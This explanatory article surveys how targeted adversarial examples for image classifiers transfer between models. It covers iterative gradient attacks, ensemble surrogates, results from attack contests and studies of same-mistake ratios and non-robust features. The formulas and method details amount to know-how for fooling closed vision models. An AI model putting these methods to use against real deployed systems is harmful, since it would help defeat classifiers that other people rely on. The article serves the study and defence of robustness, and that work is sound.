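# Transferability of adversarial examples across target classes in iterative gradient attacks

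## Adversarial examples, target classes and transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. For an image, the alteration is a faint pattern spread over the pixel values, which people often don't notice. The attacker usually computes this pattern, called the perturbation, from the inner workings of one model. The altered image often causes errors in other models too, including models of a different design that the attacker has never examined. This is called transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker can build the example on a model that anyone can download and then use it against a closed one.

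In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) call the model on which the attacker builds the example the surrogate model, and the model on which the attacker then tries it the victim model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer, so an altered photograph of a husky can be classified as "malamute", "airliner" or anything else except "husky". In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong class in advance, called the target class, and succeeds only if the victim gives that answer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transfer readily, but that targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never led a second model to predict the target class.

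### From pixel values to a class

An image classifier takes in a long list of numbers (a colour picture 299 pixels square has 268,203 of them) and computes one raw score for each class on its list. These raw scores are the logits, written *z*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss for an image *x* and a stated class *c* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class:

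$$J(x, c) = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The loss for class *c* is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of *c* and grows without limit as the probability of *c* approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss for the true class, whereas an attacker adjusts the picture and leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a husky photograph the logits 5 for "husky", 3 for "malamute" and 1 for "airliner". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the corresponding cross-entropy losses are about 0.14, 2.14 and 4.14. An untargeted attacker wants to raise the loss for "husky", and can do so by lowering the husky logit or raising either of the others, whichever is easiest. An attacker targeting "airliner" has to raise that logit above the other two, and it starts 4 below the husky logit, while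 the malamute logit starts only 2 below. With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 incorrect classes, but a targeted attack still succeeds only if the model predicts the target class.

Most of the attacks below use the cross-entropy loss. Zhao, Liu and Larson later got better targeted transfer in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) by dropping the softmax and increasing the target class's logit directly.

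### One step of the iterative attack

The attacker works under a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget on large photographs is 16, or 16/255 when researchers rescale values to between 0 and 1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments at or below 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

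The same paper introduced the attack on which most later ones build, the iterative fast gradient sign method or I-FGSM. An older method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss once and takes one large step. I-FGSM takes many small ones. Starting from the unaltered image, so that *x*₀ = *x*, the untargeted version repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)) \,\},$$

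where *y* is the true class and α is the step size. The targeted version puts the target class *t* in place of *y* and a minus sign in place of the plus, because the attacker now wants the loss to fall:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, t)) \,\}.$$

In one step of the targeted version with ε = 16 and α = 2, the attacker uses the surrogate model to compute the gradient of the loss for the target class. For each pixel value in the current image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. If a value is 120 and its gradient is +0.0004, raising it would slightly increase the loss, so the update lowers it by 2, to 118. If a neighbouring value has a gradient of −0.3, which is 750 times as steep, the update raises it by 2. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every value with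 a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

Clipping then enforces the budget. For each pixel value the rule is

$$\min\{\,255,\; x + \varepsilon,\; \max\{\,0,\; x - \varepsilon,\; x'\,\}\,\},$$

with *x* the original value and *x′* the proposed one. The value that began at 120 may wander between 104 and 136. If eight steps in a row push it down it reaches 104, and further pushes in that direction have no effect. A value that began at 250 can rise only to 255. After clipping, the attacker feeds the new image back into the surrogate and computes a fresh gradient, since the old one held only near the old image. The victim model plays no part in any of this. It receives the finished picture at the end.

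Step size and number of steps vary between papers. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps at a budget of 16, four more than a value needs to reach the limit. Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6/255 in their benchmark. They take ten steps for untargeted attacks, which add up to the full budget of 16/255, and 300 for targeted attacks. Without clipping, a value that moved in the same direction at all 300 steps would change by 30 times the budget. With clipping, the extra steps rearrange the perturbation within the same limits.

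Momentum is the most common addition. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum *g* of past gradients, beginning at zero, and step along the sign of the sum. In the targeted case,

$$g_{k+1} = \mu \cdot g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1}) \,\}.$$

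This method, MI-FGSM, is meant to steady the direction of the updates and carry the example past poor local optima, which tend to work only against the surrogate. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because gradients differ in scale from step to step, and one unusually large gradient could otherwise dominate the running sum. I-FGSM does not need this division because the sign function discards scale.

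A few untargeted results from Wang and colleagues show that success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on other models. They used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the surrogate and tested the examples on two other convolutional networks and on ViT, a vision transformer. The figures are the percentages of examples that each model misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
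|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM succeeds almost every time on the surrogate, but on each of these three victim models it does worse than the single-step attack. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the small greedy steps settle on a perturbation that fits the details of one model. Adding momentum raises the success rate on the victims to somewhat above that of the single-step attack, without lowering it on the surrogate.

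### The images

Experiments in this field mostly use CIFAR-10, which has small labelled photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has much larger ones in a thousand classes, including many dog breeds. Researchers usually test targeted attacks on a separate set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, each with a true label and an assigned target label. This set was originally the development set for a 2017 contest between attacks and defences at the machine learning conference NIPS.

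*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers gathered pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This presumably favours photographs that are easy for ordinary classifiers, since a picture entered the set only if one of them had labelled it correctly.

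### Three questions about classes

"Transfer across classes" can refer to several different things, and results on one of them need not carry over to another.

Most often the question is whether the victim model gives the class that the attacker aimed at. The measure for this is the targeted transfer rate. For *N* images, with *v* the victim model, *t*ᵢ the target class for image *i* and *x*ᵢᵃᵈᵛ the adversarial example made from it,

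$$\text{targeted transfer rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, v(x_i^{adv}) = t_i \,\big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues call the same quantity the matching rate. The untargeted rate replaces the condition with *v*(*x*ᵢᵃᵈᵛ) ≠ *y*ᵢ, so that any departure from the true class counts.

An invented count shows how far apart the two can be. An attacker makes 100 targeted examples, and the surrogate model assigns every one of them to its target class. The victim model then gives

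- the true class for 35,
- the target class for 4,
- some other wrong class for 61.

The untargeted rate is 65% and the targeted transfer rate is 4%. The attack usually changes the victim model's prediction, but rarely to the class the attacker chose. For example, a husky image aimed at "airliner" may be classified as "malamute". Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, call targeted attacks strictly more difficult than untargeted ones. On a single set of examples, the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

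Whether 4% is a poor result depends on the number of classes. If the victim's 65 errors were spread evenly over all the wrong classes, a ten-class dataset would produce about seven hits on the target by chance, and a thousand-class dataset would produce fewer than one hit in ten repetitions of the whole experiment. Real errors cluster in similar classes, so this estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to compare targeted rates from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet directly. Untargeted rates include mistakes that the victim would have made on the unaltered image, unless the experimenters remove such images first, as Liu and colleagues did by keeping only images that all their models classified correctly.

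The 2017 contest provides figures for untargeted and targeted attacks, though the attacks in the two categories were different. The organisers ran every attack against every submitted defence, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and scored each attack by the share of defence-image pairs on which it succeeded. According to the report by Kurakin and colleagues, the best untargeted attack scored 0.78 and the best targeted attack 0.40. A team from Tsinghua University won both tracks. Every targeted attack had at least one defence against which it never produced the target class. The score of 0.40 probably overstates targeted transfer. The winning team wrote that it had observed no transfer in its targeted attacks and had therefore optimised its examples against several commonly used models, so some of its successes may well have been against defences built on those models.

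Success may also depend on which target class the attacker picks. The targeted transfer rate doesn't show this because it is an average over images and targets. A rate of 30% could mean 30% for every target, or 60% for half of them and 0% for the rest. Kurakin and colleagues were partly concerned with the choice of target when they introduced a targeted version of their attack in 2016. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they found uninteresting. They instead targeted the class the model rated least likely for each image, which produced mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

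Other experimenters have chosen targets differently. Liu and colleagues picked them by hand to be far in meaning from the true class, and Zhao and colleagues mostly used the labels assigned in the 1,000-image set. Zhao and colleagues also varied the target from the model's second-ranked class for the original image to its last-ranked class, and found that transfer became harder as the rank fell. Two papers can therefore report different transfer rates for the same attack only because one chose easier targets.

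The perturbation δ is the difference between an adversarial example and the original image. An attacker can compute δ from a photograph of a husky, add it to a photograph of a teapot, and see whether the model also assigns the result to the target class. Researchers call a δ that works on many images a universal perturbation. Zhao and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations without using any photographs. They started I-FGSM from a uniform grey image, computed a single perturbation for each target class, and added it to all 1,000 images in the set.

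This kind of transfer can succeed or fail within a single model, and a perturbation that carries over from huskies to teapots on the surrogate may still fail on another network. Untargeted results can also mislead here. Liu and colleagues noted that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, working at the same time, had found universal perturbations that transfer across both images and ImageNet models. That work examined only whether the models erred, and left open whether they would all err towards the same chosen class.

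## The first ImageNet tests of targeted transfer

Before 2016, researchers had measured transfer mostly on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues measured it on ImageNet and were, by their own account, the first to test whether a second model also predicts the attacker's target class, not just a wrong class. Their results and those of the 2017 and 2018 attack contests are now out of date because later attacks, such as those in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, achieved higher transfer rates.

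### Five models and a hundred photographs

Liu and colleagues downloaded five trained ImageNet models. Three of them, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, share a design and differ mainly in depth. The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, have different designs. They used each model to make adversarial examples from 100 photographs, then tested those examples on the other four models.

Their main attack was iterative, but it was not I-FGSM. It took 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients. It also had no fixed perturbation budget. The experimenters controlled the size of the change through the step size and reported it afterwards as the root mean square deviation over the *N* pixel values,

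$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x^{adv}_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The main single-surrogate tests altered images more heavily than most later work did. Their RMSD was about 23, whereas an attack with a budget of 16 cannot exceed an RMSD of 16, and reaches it only if every pixel value changes by the full 16.

At this distortion, the victim models misclassified between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples, depending on the pair of models. Some of those errors had little to do with the attack, since random noise of about the same RMSD made the models misclassify 14% to 33% of the photographs. At a lower RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6, the examples still fooled the surrogate every time, but the other models classified at least 84% of them correctly.

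The surrogate assigned every targeted example to its target class, but the targeted transfer rate to the other models was between 0% and 4%. Since 4% is four photographs, the differences between pairs of models are weak evidence that some pairs transfer better than others. With the RMSD raised to about 31, the rate was still between 0% and 5%. Even when Liu and colleagues counted an example as successful if the target was among the victim's five most probable classes, no pair of models exceeded 11%.

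### One inequality or all of them

Part of the difference between the two goals follows from how a classifier chooses its answer. Suppose the victim has *C* classes and the true class is *y*. Ignoring ties, an untargeted example succeeds if

$$z_j > z_y \quad \text{for at least one } j \neq y,$$

so any one of the *C* − 1 wrong logits will do. A targeted example for class *t* succeeds only if

$$z_t > z_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq t,$$

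which is *C* − 1 inequalities that must all hold together. On ImageNet that makes 999 conditions.

The count exaggerates the difference, because most classes are never plausible predictions for a given picture. But the attack fails if even one rival class outscores the target on the victim, and that rival may be a class that scores poorly on the surrogate. The attacker can see the surrogate's logits and push down whichever rival is ahead, but can't do this on the victim because its logits are hidden.

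A made-up example with two input values, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both models have three classes, and the true class has a logit of 1 everywhere. The logits for the two wrong classes are

- surrogate: *z*₁ = 2*a* and *z*₂ = 2*b*,
- victim: *z*₁ = 1.2*a* + *b* and *z*₂ = 1.5*a* − *b*.

The original input is (0, 0), which both models classify correctly, and the attacker's target is class 1. On the surrogate, the gradient of *z*₁ points straight along *a*. The table lists the logits in the order true class, class 1, class 2.

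| Step | Surrogate | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0): true class | (1, 0, 0): true class |
| Length 0.9 along the surrogate's gradient | (1, 1.80, 0): class 1 | (1, 1.08, 1.35): class 2 |
| Length 1.8 in the same direction | (1, 3.60, 0): class 1 | (1, 2.16, 2.70): class 2 |
| Length 0.9 along the two models' summed gradients | (1, 1.72, 0.54): class 1 | (1, 1.30, 1.02): class 1 |

The step of 0.9 would succeed as an untargeted attack, because the victim no longer predicts the true class, but it fails as a targeted one. The target's logit on the victim rose above that of the true class, but class 2's logit rose faster. A longer step doesn't help, because in this direction the victim's *z*₂ grows by 1.5 for every 1.2 that *z*₁ grows.

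Adding the two models' gradients for *z*₁ gives (3.2, 1), and a step of 0.9 in that direction ends at about (0.86, 0.27). The small movement along *b* raises the victim's *z*₁ and lowers its *z*₂, so both models now give class 1. However, the attacker used the victim's own gradient to find this direction, so a real test of transfer needs a third model that was not used in the optimisation.

### Optimising against several models

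The ensemble attack that Liu and colleagues proposed works on the same principle. With *k* surrogate models, where *p*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability that model *i* gives to the target class, the attacker minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, p_t^{(i)}(x^{adv}),$$

where the weights α add up to one. Liu and colleagues gave four of their models equal weight and kept the fifth as the victim, repeating the experiment until each model had been the victim once. In the table, the single-surrogate column gives the range over the four possible surrogates, at an RMSD of about 31. The ensemble examples had an RMSD of 30 to 31, so extra distortion does not account for the improvement. All figures are percentages.

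| Victim | Single surrogate | Ensemble of the other four | Ensemble, target in victim's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–5 | 38 | 87 |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2 | 43 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0–2 | 46 | 86 |
| VGG-16 | 1–2 | 24 | 51 |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1 | 11 | 32 |

The ResNets' high rates may be partly due to their similar architectures, since whenever one of them was the victim, the other two were in the ensemble. The ensemble had no close relatives of VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, so the rates for those two are probably a better guide to how well the attack works on an unfamiliar architecture. Untargeted examples needed much less distortion. At an RMSD of about 17, the left-out model misclassified at least 94% of the photographs when the untargeted examples were made with the ensemble.

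*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported less success with the ensemble attack, which achieved untargeted success rates near 100% but a very low targeted success rate.

Even models inside Liu's ensembles did not always give the target class. Their rates ranged from 63% to 99%. One possible reason is the average inside the logarithm. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one model gives the target a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average is about 0.45 and the loss only 0.80, although the second model is nowhere near the target. When the weights are equal, the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the models' separate cross-entropy gradients, and each model's weight is its share of the total probability:

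$$w_i = \frac{p_t^{(i)}}{\sum_k p_t^{(k)}}.$$

The model whose prediction most needs to change therefore gets a weight of about 0.001. Liu and colleagues may have reduced this effect by computing a separate Adam update for each model and adding the updates together, because Adam enlarges steps where gradients are small.

The FatFingers team, which came third in the targeted track of the 2017 contest, averaged the models' losses instead. In the example above, the average loss is 3.51, and both models' gradients have equal weight. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is an upper bound on Liu's loss, which is computed from the averaged probabilities. According to the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, the team's targeted attacks did better this way for a given number of iterations. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits before applying softmax and found that this worked better than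 averaging either the probabilities or the losses.

Liu and colleagues also tried their examples on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose models and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true class to 57% of the targeted examples built on VGG-16 alone, and labels close to the target to 2%. For examples built on an ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. For instance, when the original image showed a dog sled and the target was "rosehip", Clarifai returned labels including "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". Clarifai used its own list of labels, so the experimenters had to judge by eye which ones were close to the target. This makes the 18% more subjective than the targeted transfer rates on the five ImageNet models.

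### Maps of the decision regions

To investigate these results, Liu and colleagues mapped the classes around a photograph of an anemone fish. They chose two perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, one along VGG-16's gradient and the other random. They added varying amounts of each to the photograph and recorded each model's classification.

The boundary of the true class was in nearly the same place for all five models, so a perturbation that moves the image across it on one model tends to do so on the others. Close to the boundary, the models sometimes also predicted the same wrong class. All three ResNets, for example, first misclassified the fish as an orange. Farther out, the predicted classes differed, even among the ResNets.

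Each map also contained few of the thousand classes: 9 for ResNet-50, 10 for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. Moving within the plane could not reach the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why single-step targeted attacks failed. These attacks search along one line, and even on the surrogate they gave the target class for only about 1% of the photographs. The explanation is only partial because the map followed the gradient away from the true class, whereas a targeted attack follows a gradient towards the target.

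A second map used the direction from the same photograph to a targeted example built on every model except ResNet-101. The four surrogates' regions for the target class lined up well. ResNet-101's region for the target had nearly the same centre but was much smaller, so an example could easily land inside the four larger regions but outside ResNet-101's. Maps of a single photograph are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the ensemble attack's intermediate success rates.

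The gradients had little in common. Averaged over the photographs, the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine in the made-up example above is 0.77, so an attacker has much less shared direction to exploit in real models. The overlap is probably still more than chance, because two random directions in a picture 224 pixels square, which has about 150,000 values, typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size. An attacker who adds four perpendicular gradients of equal length moves at 60 degrees to each of them, and so makes only half as much immediate progress on any one model as by following that model's gradient alone.

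### What the contest entrants found

Entrants to the 2017 contest also had difficulty with targeted transfer. FatFingers ran ten-step targeted attacks from single surrogates on 1,000 images and tested the results on many other models. The attacks lowered those models' accuracy, but their success rate on the target class was close to zero. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, concluded that his targeted attack did not transfer well. His untargeted attack randomly distorted the image during optimisation, but he left this out of the targeted attack. When he tried it there, it severely reduced success even on the surrogates, which typically predicted a wrong class other than the target.

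The winning targeted score probably reached 0.40 in large part because defences were built on models that the attackers also had. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) accompanied the release of an Inception-ResNet-v2 model trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. The paper reports that most of the final submissions built on this model. The winning team gave the same model two thirds of the weight in its ensemble for budgets below 8/255, and four elevenths for larger ones.

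A second contest, CAAD 2018, had nearly the same rules but fixed the perturbation budget at 32, twice the earlier maximum, and cut the computing time from five seconds per image to one. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe their entries, which won both attack tracks. They tested targeted attacks on models in their ensemble and on NASNet, which was outside it. They started with the 2017 winners' momentum attack and ensemble, then tried two changes.

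One technique was to randomly resize the picture slightly and pad it with zeros before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation could not depend on the exact position of every pixel. The other was to blur the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which gives neighbouring pixels similar updates. The figures are the percentages of the 1,000 images that each model assigned to the target class. The ensemble included both Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

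| Attack | Iterations | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 99.7 | 87.4 | 0.12 |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100 | 96.4 | 0.52 |
| With random resizing | 10 | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 |
| With random resizing | 100 | 97.4 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| With random resizing | 1,000 | 100 | 91.7 | 71.5 |
| With blurred gradients | 10 | 99.8 | 82.4 | 29.6 |
| With both | 10 | 98.1 | 72.7 | 45.9 |

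The momentum attack produced almost no targeted transfer, even with a hundred times as many iterations and twice the perturbation budget used in 2017. NASNet misclassified 92.9% of the images under the untargeted version, which used a larger ensemble and only seven iterations.

These figures are much lower than those Liu and colleagues obtained with their ensembles, and the choice of surrogates is one likely reason. Four of the five models in the 2017 winners' targeted ensemble were versions of Inception-v3, and four of the five had been trained to resist attacks. Liu's ensembles combined different architectures, all trained normally. The optimisers and victim models also differed, however, so this comparison can't establish whether the surrogates caused the gap.

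Random resizing helped greatly, but only over many iterations. At ten iterations, it lowered the rates on the surrogates and barely changed the rate on NASNet. Huang had a similar experience the year before with a different kind of random distortion, though the contest's time limit may well have kept him from seeing a benefit that longer runs would have shown. Sharma and colleagues had time for only ten iterations under the 2018 rules, so they combined resizing with blurred gradients, applying the resizing at random in half of the iterations of their final entry. They had no good explanation for why the blurring worked so well.

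## When two models are fooled into different wrong classes

The targeted transfer rate counts an attack as a failure whether the victim model still predicts the true class or predicts a wrong class that the attacker did not choose. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted these two outcomes separately for both untargeted and targeted attacks. They then tried to explain how two models can misclassify the same image as different wrong classes.

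### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Let *s* be the surrogate model and *v* the victim. Waseda and colleagues count an adversarial example *x′*, made from an image *x* of true class *y*, only if

$$s(x) = y, \qquad v(x) = y, \qquad s(x') = y_1 \neq y.$$

Both models must classify the original image correctly, and the example must fool the surrogate. Among the examples that meet these conditions,

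- the unfooled ratio is the share with *v*(*x′*) = *y*,
- the same-mistake ratio is the share with *v*(*x′*) = *y*₁,
- the different-mistake ratio is the share to which the victim gives any other class.

The unfooled, same-mistake and different-mistake ratios add up to one, and the last two add up to the fooled ratio. In the earlier invented count of 100 targeted examples, the three ratios are 35%, 4% and 61% if the victim classified all the original images correctly.

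The same-mistake ratio is similar to the targeted transfer rate but differs in two ways. If the attacker aims at "frog" and both models classify the image as "dog", the ratio counts this as the same mistake, even though the targeted attack has failed. The ratio also leaves out every example that failed on the surrogate, so an attack that often fails there can still have a high same-mistake ratio.

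### Victims that are nearly copies of the surrogate

Waseda and colleagues ran their main experiments on three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (larger photographs, but only 5,000 for training). They trained VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and smaller convolutional and fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST.

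The experimenters trained each architecture three times, twice from the same initial weights and once from different ones. Two models that start from the same weights differ only through chance events in training, such as the order of the images. The experimenters also used versions of the surrogate saved earlier in its training as victims, so the victims ranged from unrelated architectures to models almost identical to the surrogate.

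Their iterative attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM. The budget limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the largest single change,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

with pixel values between 0 and 1. They set ε to 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5.0 on STL-10. A perturbation of length 1.0 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about 4.6/255. The attack took ten steps of length ε/5, and they also tried a single-step version. Targeted attacks used a random target class for each image. For each dataset, they tested 2,000 images that all the models classified correctly.

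Most of the victims' errors were same mistakes, meaning that the victim chose the same wrong class as the surrogate. If a fooled victim chose at random among the nine wrong classes, only one error in nine would match, so the agreement was far above chance. Victims more similar to the surrogate made more errors and more same mistakes. To measure similarity, Waseda and colleagues moved each image along the surrogate's gradient and recorded how far it had to go before each model changed its answer. In every case they plotted, the average difference between the two distances correlated with the same-mistake ratio at below −0.90.

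The correlation between the fooled ratio and the same-mistake ratio was above 0.99. This has been taken as a sign that the ability to fool a victim at all is closely tied to the ability to push it towards a particular class, but part of the correlation arises because the fooled ratio is the sum of the same-mistake and different-mistake ratios. If the different-mistake ratio were exactly 10% for every victim, the correlation would be 1 whatever the cause of the errors. The high correlation is mainly evidence that different mistakes vary little from one victim to the next, while same mistakes vary a lot.

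Different mistakes occurred even between nearly identical models. On STL-10, the single-step targeted attack had a different-mistake ratio of around 20% between models with the same architecture and initial weights. Different mistakes also occurred between the surrogate and its own earlier versions. Maps of the decision regions, drawn using Liu and colleagues' method, contained areas where a model gave a different wrong class from the one it had given 20 epochs (passes through the training data) earlier.

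Larger perturbations did not remove the different mistakes either. On CIFAR-10, the same-mistake ratio rose with ε, while the different-mistake ratio stayed almost constant or rose too. Similarly, in the earlier worked example of two models, a longer step in the surrogate's direction left the victim in a different wrong class from the surrogate. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't correct the mismatch by enlarging the perturbation. This is fair for the different-mistake ratio, but where that ratio stays constant and the same-mistake ratio rises, different mistakes become a smaller share of the victim's errors.

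### A hundred kinds of aircraft

Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on FGVC-Aircraft to see how the number of classes and their similarity affect the result. The dataset has 10,000 photographs of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. With 100 classes, random errors would match the surrogate's class only about 1% of the time.

Untargeted attacks still frequently caused both models to make the same mistake. When the victim made a different mistake, it often predicted another aircraft from the same manufacturer as the surrogate's prediction. Two models trained on the same photographs probably have similar neighbouring classes for a given aircraft, and an untargeted attack reaches those classes first.

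Targeted attacks did much worse. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, same mistakes made up 9.4% of the victim's errors under the single-step attack, 6.0% under ten-step PGD and 9.8% under the momentum attack. The different mistakes under PGD were more often spread across manufacturers. On CIFAR-10, same mistakes made up 63% of the errors for the same attack between the same two architectures, according to counts from Waseda and colleagues' ensemble experiment.

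Both results are about six times the chance level, which is one in 99 for the 6.0% on the aircraft dataset and one in nine for the 63% on CIFAR-10. Chance is only a rough baseline, and the datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that same mistakes are the majority on CIFAR-10 in large part because it has so few classes. ImageNet, with a thousand classes, is more like the aircraft dataset in this respect.

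Waseda and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks use patterns that only the surrogate responds to because their goal is harder. They add that the differences between targeted and untargeted attacks are not fully understood.

### Non-robust features

Their explanation of both kinds of mistake builds on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often contain real information about the class. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a problem with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

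$$\mathbb{E}[\, y \cdot f(x) \,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

that is, if it tends to have the same sign as the class. A useful feature is also γ-robust if it remains useful after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, \inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta) \,\big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second. Suppose one feature has an average of 0.8 in the first formula and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.7, so it is robust. Suppose another has an average of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by up to 0.5. Its worst-case average is −0.2, so it helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong class on attacked ones. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features because it ignores the attacker.

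Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations carry such features by relabelling adversarial examples and training on them:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class *t* and make a targeted adversarial example, with an overall length of at most 0.5.
3. Label the altered picture *t*. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
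4. Train a new model from scratch on these pictures and labels.
5. Test the new model on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

With random targets, the new model reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing that helps on such pictures if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which each class always had the next class as its target. Accuracy was still 43.7%, even though the visible content of the training pictures misleads the new model in this version, because every dog picture has the same wrong label. On a version of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

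One objection is that the new model merely copies the first model through its outputs, which is called distillation. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on their paper, Ilyas and colleagues say the experiment also works when the two models have different architectures, so the new model can't be recovering the first model's weights. They accept that it may be copying the first model's features, which is what they claim happens.

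One explanation for transfer is that two models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target examples made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these fixed-target examples. The same pattern held for targeted transfer, which matters more here because it depends on which wrong class the second model predicts. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and it comes from just five architectures.

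### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attacker can also make examples that contain almost nothing of this kind. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more copies from different initial weights. His attack lowers

$$J_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{f_i}(x', y),$$

where *J* is the cross-entropy loss, *f* the attacked model and *f*ᵢ the other copies. The first term pushes the attacked model to the target class *t*. The second keeps the copies at the true class *y*, which discourages any change that would affect them all. He then tried the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the optimisation. The figures are percentages of targeted successes on CIFAR-10.

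| Budget | Attack | Attacked model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value | PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 |
| 8/255 per value | Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| Overall length 2.5 | PGD | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Overall length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 |

Ordinary PGD achieved high targeted transfer here, unlike in the early ImageNet tests, but the new model had the same architecture as the surrogate and there were only ten classes. Nakkiran's examples worked as well as PGD's on the attacked model but hardly at all on the new one.

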